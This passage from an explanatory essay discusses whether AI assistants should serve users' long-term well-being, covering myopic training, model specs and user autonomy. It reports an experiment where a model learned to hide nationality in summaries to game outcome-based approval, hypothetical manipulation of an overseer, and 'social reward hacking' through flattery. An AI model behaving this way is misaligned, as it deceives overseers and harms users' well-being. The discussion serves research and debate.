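A model trained for one step at a time can therefore still learn to make long-term plans, if planning helps it predict what the overseer will approve. Ngo argued that it could also learn to manipulate. Suppose a model writes a novel one paragraph at a time and plans to include propaganda. To judge the first paragraph, the overseer has to imagine the rest of the book. If the overseer can imagine it well enough to judge its quality, the imagined propaganda may be persuasive enough to sway that judgement.

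Shah agreed that short-horizon training does not guarantee short-sighted thinking, but still defended it. He argued that a small mistake in a long-horizon reward can make a disastrous plan score best, whereas a small mistake in approval is less likely to do so because a person would object to the plan's steps. He gave the example of a program that learned to steer a racing boat in circles to collect points, which a person judging each action would not have approved. Shah also suggested that an overseer could watch everything that followed an action before deciding whether to approve it. Ngo replied that this would restore the incentive to manipulate, because the overseer would then reward every step that had led to a misleadingly good result.

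MONA, on which Shah is the senior author, supports part of each position. Farquhar and colleagues repeated the loan experiment with approval that depended on outcomes. They let a fixed copy of the model finish each case and used the resulting decision to score the summary. The model again learned to hide nationality in its tone, which is consistent with Ngo's reply. But when approval did not depend on outcomes, the cheating disappeared in all three settings, even though the approval was far from perfect. That supports Shah's claim that a judge can block a harmful plan without foreseeing it in detail. However, the researchers designed these settings to make the cheating possible, and none involved advising a person over time.

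It remains disputed whether people can judge an action without predicting its consequences. They clearly can for some replies. A clinician can see that an assistant has lied, or has given the same reassurance for the ninth week running, without predicting what will happen next. But they cannot judge advice about whether a particular woman should give up her job to become a translator in this way, because the answer depends on facts that nobody has yet. A judge who relies on general rules in such cases may be confidently wrong for years.

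Later outcomes can help correct such a judge without being used directly to reward the assistant. A developer could randomly assign users to assistants trained on different clinicians' standards, follow the users for three months, and let the clinicians revise their standards in light of the results. Outcomes would still influence training, so this gives up some of the protection that MONA offers. But the clinicians could ask why an assistant's users reported being happier, and refuse to reward it if they were happier because it had talked them out of what they wanted.

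## Who decides what is good for a user in the long run?

A clinician who refuses to reward an assistant for talking a woman out of her ambition is judging what is good for her. The woman may disagree, and so may the company that trained the assistant. Writers on AI assistants disagree about how much of this judgement should be left to the user, and about whether the user's own wishes are a stable guide.

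### Doing what the user asks

The simplest answer is that adults should decide for themselves. On this view, an assistant should do what an adult asks, within the limits of safety and the law, and should not volunteer concern about the rest of their life. Overriding people's choices for their own good is paternalism, and a program that has seen a few messages has little standing to do it.

OpenAI's staff argued about this question before ChatGPT existed. In 2020 the company supplied the language model behind the companion app Replika, and many users fell in love with their chatbots. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some employees thought this use of the model was too risky, while others argued that adults should be allowed to do what they wanted. OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together.

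OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives a more general reason for deferring to users. If OpenAI trained its models to follow only the instructions it considered good for society, it would be deciding what is moral for a vast number of people. OpenAI adds that a model rarely knows the user's full situation. When someone asks for help with a business plan for a tobacco company, OpenAI wants the model to write the plan without lecturing the user on ethics.

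The case for deference is weaker when people cannot see how a choice affects them. Students who practised with GPT Base did not notice that they had learned less, and the worried user may not know that reassurance can prolong a worry. If the assistant tells her this once and still gives her the answer she wants, the decision remains hers and she is better informed when she makes it.

### A mode that users choose

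Anderson and colleagues want every provider to offer at least one widely available mode trained and tested for long-term well-being. Users would have to switch it on and could choose the assistant's role. A concierge does what the user asks, a collaborator thinks the problem through with them, and a coach challenges them. If the worried user chose the concierge, it would reassure her. The coach might point out that she has asked the same question for nine weeks and suggest waiting until morning. It would briefly explain why in terms of her own goals, and she could overrule it or change its role.

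Under the proposal, the assistant would also look for patterns over time, such as lost sleep or repeated requests for reassurance, tell the user what it had noticed and ask whether she wanted it to take a different role. Providers would disclose what each mode optimises for and repeat the same tests after major updates.

Anderson and colleagues compare an assistant that considers a user's long-term good to a parent who refuses a child's demands for candy and to a mentor who criticises a bad idea. The mentor is the better model for assisting adults, because people choose their mentors and can leave them.

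One of the four objections they consider is that ordinary preference training already produces assistants that most people find useful, whereas a well-being objective could make them intrusive. They reply that the default assistant can stay as it is, with the coach as an option. This answers the objection but limits the benefit. If 10% of people with a recurring worry switch on the coach, and it raises their chance of recovery by 20 percentage points, recovery among everyone with such a worry rises by only two points. The people who switch it on may also be the ones who already suspect that reassurance isn't helping. The default assistant could suggest the coach when it noticed a recurring worry, but then it would already be looking beyond the immediate request.

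Another objection is that long-term outcomes are too noisy and too private to use in training. Anderson and colleagues reply that companies already optimise for engagement and retention, which also affect people's lives, and that nobody audits those effects. That is a good argument against using engagement and retention, but it does not make follow-up surveys accurate enough to train on. A developer could start with the cheapest of the three training signals they propose, helpful features of single replies, but it would be selling a "long-term" mode without knowing whether those features helped anyone later.

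The third objection is that any definition of well-being imposes someone's values. Anderson and colleagues answer that the assistant should give users a choice, state its reasons and let them override it, though they concede that default settings and labels can still steer people. Their answer does not settle which choice should count when a user changes her mind. The worried user might choose the coach on a calm Wednesday and want the concierge on Sunday evening. If she can switch with one tap, the coach will be of little use when she most needs it. If she can't, the assistant is holding her to a choice she no longer wants. She could address this in advance by asking for a ten-minute delay before any switch, so that any obstacle is one she chose herself.

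Finally, some people think better product design would be enough, without changing how models are trained. Anderson and colleagues expect that training a model for approval will keep undermining whatever instructions the product gives it. The evidence is mixed. Better instructions and teachers' notes were enough to make GPT Tutor better for students than GPT Base, but therapy-based instructions did not improve the results of GPT-4o's personal advice. Neither trial included a model trained for later outcomes, so we don't know whether such training would have done more.

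Users also cannot consent for other people when they choose a role for the assistant. A man who selects the concierge and asks for help with a furious message to his sister has consented only for himself. Anderson and colleagues would therefore add limits on harm to others that apply whichever role the user picks.

### When the assistant changes what the user wants

Both of these views rely on the user's wishes, expressed either in a request or in a choice of mode. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* that the assistant partly shapes those wishes. They use "socioaffective alignment" to mean fitting an AI system to a person's goals while accounting for how the person and the system influence each other.

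In one account, close relationships have three features: each party's behaviour affects the other, neither would be easy to replace, and past interactions influence later ones. A user's relationship with an assistant that remembers her and acts on her behalf can seem to have all three. Perceiving a relationship is enough to affect her, whether or not the assistant feels anything. She may then want to please it or become readier to take its advice. Her goals and her ratings of the assistant can both change, so a developer that trains on either is training toward a target that shifts.

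The paper calls the resulting failure "social reward hacking". An assistant does this when it uses social cues to change what people want or perceive, and so gets longer conversations or better ratings while harming their long-term psychological well-being. This can happen without anyone intending it. A user may grow attached to an assistant that never criticises her, and the developer may see only that she is satisfied.

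Kirk and colleagues describe three dilemmas, each linked to a basic psychological need. To help people feel competent, an assistant has to balance what they want now against what would help them develop. To protect their autonomy, it has to influence them without making their choices for them. To meet their need for connection, it has to offer company without displacing other people. They suggest deliberately adding some friction, such as a small obstacle to getting AI help, so that users keep their skills. They would also let the assistant persuade users with evidence and sound argument, if users want that.

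The month-long trial of relationship-seeking assistants supports the claim that preferences change, because the warmer versions made people more inclined to seek AI companionship but did not make them healthier. A developer that took this new preference as proof of benefit would be justifying its product with a preference the product had created.

Holding people to their original wishes would not solve the problem. The man with the drinking plan might decide after three months that he would rather stop altogether. An assistant that helped him stop would have failed if judged by his first target. A better test is how he came to change his mind. The change is more likely to be his own if the assistant gave him accurate reasons openly and he still holds the new view after some weeks without using the assistant. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that telling legitimate change from undue influence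 is difficult in practice.

### What developers tell their models

Developers have had to write instructions before this debate is settled. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is a public document describing how the company wants its models to behave. The October 2025 edition directs models to consider users' long-term goals, but most of its instructions on the subject require the model to make its own judgement.

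| OpenAI's instruction | What the model still has to judge |
|---|---|
| Consider how to help with long-term goals, but do not pursue them beyond what the user's instructions state or imply | What the goals are, if the user has not said |
| Push back politely if a request runs against the user's best interests, then respect the user's decision | Whether it does run against them, and whether to speak up |
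| Assume that users have a weak preference for truth, kindness and fulfilling their potential, unless evidence suggests otherwise | What counts as such evidence |
| Avoid encouraging isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant | When support has turned into reliance |

The last instruction comes from a section called "Respect real-world ties", which OpenAI added that month. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the section has "root" status, which means neither users nor the companies that build on the model can override it. An adult who wants ChatGPT to encourage emotional reliance therefore cannot get it to do so by asking. OpenAI added stricter principles for users under 18 in December 2025 and clarified in August 2026 how models should relate to teenagers.

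Anthropic leaves more to its model's judgement. Its first constitution for Claude, in 2023, was a set of short rules for choosing between replies. *Living constitutions* (2026), which compares the versions, traces those rules to sources as varied as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. The current constitution favours broad values and good judgement over rigid rules, and gives Claude ethical considerations without fully specifying what care or virtue requires. *Claude's constitution* uses words such as "virtue" and "wisdom" because Anthropic expects the model to reason with human concepts. The company says in *Claude's new constitution* that explaining its reasons makes training more likely to produce good values.

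Specific rules make it easier for outsiders to tell whether a reply broke one, and OpenAI has published tests for checking this. Broad values may work better in unforeseen situations. The two approaches differ less on personal problems, because someone also has to interpret a rule about a user's "best interests." Both companies acknowledge that their models do not always behave as the documents describe.

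OpenAI's rules forbid its models from pursuing revenue for the company. OpenAI also says it intends to optimise replies for users' benefit rather than for "non-beneficial time-on-site". Someone has to decide which time is beneficial, and OpenAI's staff have commercial targets to meet.

### The complaints about GPT-5

GPT-5 validated users less than GPT-4o and pushed back against delusional thinking. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the non-profit Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems, although it missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. Some users complained that GPT-5 was colder and felt they had lost a friend.

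OpenAI restored GPT-4o for subscribers and let people choose a personality for ChatGPT, such as "candid" or "friendly". In mid-October Altman said the company had mitigated the serious mental health issues and ChatGPT could be more like a friend again. The same month Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users. An attached memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

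The complaints show that some users feel worse off when an assistant validates them less. People who had valued the old manner lost it without being asked, and an expert's preference for the new model does not justify dismissing their loss. But the complaints do not show how many users felt this way or whether GPT-5 served them worse over time. Some of the disappointment might have faded, since people's preference for the warmer versions shrank during the month-long trial. However, the volunteers in that trial were getting to know a new assistant and had not just lost a familiar one.

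Warmth can also be separated from agreement. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments on personal conflicts, a warmer tone did not significantly change people's judgements, but endorsement did. A developer could therefore restore a friendly manner without the flattery. OpenAI has kept adjusting its default model's tone, making it more conversational in January 2026 and more "measured and grounded" in February. In March it cut teasing phrases such as "You'll never believe…", which resemble the hints that kept people talking longest in the companion-app experiments.

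### Three requests

Who decides what is good for a student depends on which app she uses. OpenAI's Model Spec gives the example of a maths problem on a tutoring company's app, where the company has told the model to give only hints. The model should keep giving hints even if the student wants just the answer and tells it to ignore that instruction. If she asks ChatGPT directly, no such instruction applies.

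The argument from adult autonomy applies only weakly to the student, since she is about 14 and her teachers and parents have a say in her education. If she has said that she wants to pass next month's exam, that goal largely resolves the conflict. The assistant can offer a hint, explain that the exam will test what she can do alone, and give the solution if she still wants it after an attempt. If she hasn't stated such a goal, the case is less clear. She may already understand the method and be checking her work, and an adult asking the same question to measure a real garden would have no use for a lesson. One answer will hardly matter. The danger is that she makes a habit of asking for them, which the assistant can detect only if it remembers earlier conversations.

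In the second request, a man who has told the assistant he wants to drink less asks for a cocktail recipe. His goal doesn't rule out the cocktail, which may fit within his weekly target or be for guests. A concierge would give him the recipe, and a coach might add one sentence offering an alcohol-free version or asking whether he wants to count the drink. Refusing would treat a goal he set for himself as a rule for the assistant to enforce. It could also teach him to stop mentioning alcohol, and the assistant would then know less about how he was doing.

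A more specific statement would resolve the conflict. If he had said, "Remind me of my target whenever I ask about drinks on a weeknight," the reminder would be part of what he asked for. If he had said that his doctor had told him to stop drinking completely, the assistant would have a stronger reason to raise the matter before giving a recipe. Even then, his statement may be out of date, so an assistant that relies on a remark from eight months ago should first ask whether it still holds.

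The last user describes a recurring fear, says she wants to be rid of it, and declines all follow-up. The three views agree that the assistant should not message her. Anderson and colleagues make follow-up optional, and OpenAI forbids a model to exceed the limits a user has agreed to, even when doing so seems to be in the user's interest. Wanting to be rid of the fear does not mean she has agreed to messages about it.

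The best argument for contacting her anyway is that the caring letters may have prevented suicides among people who had refused further treatment. Unlike those people, however, she has refused the contact itself, just as a few veterans did when they opted out of the cards.

The views differ if she comes back and raises the fear again. She may have meant only that she did not want notifications, or that she did not want the assistant to bring up the past at all. The assistant can ask her once which she meant and remember the answer. If she wants each conversation to start fresh, it has to accept that it may give her the same reassurance every week. It can still explain within a conversation how reassurance can keep a worry going.

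If a user declines follow-up, the assistant can still respond to an emergency she describes during a conversation. If she says she intends to kill herself, it should urge her to seek help and explain how to get it. OpenAI can also alert parents when a child indicates plans for self-harm, so a teenager's refusal of all follow-up would not be final.
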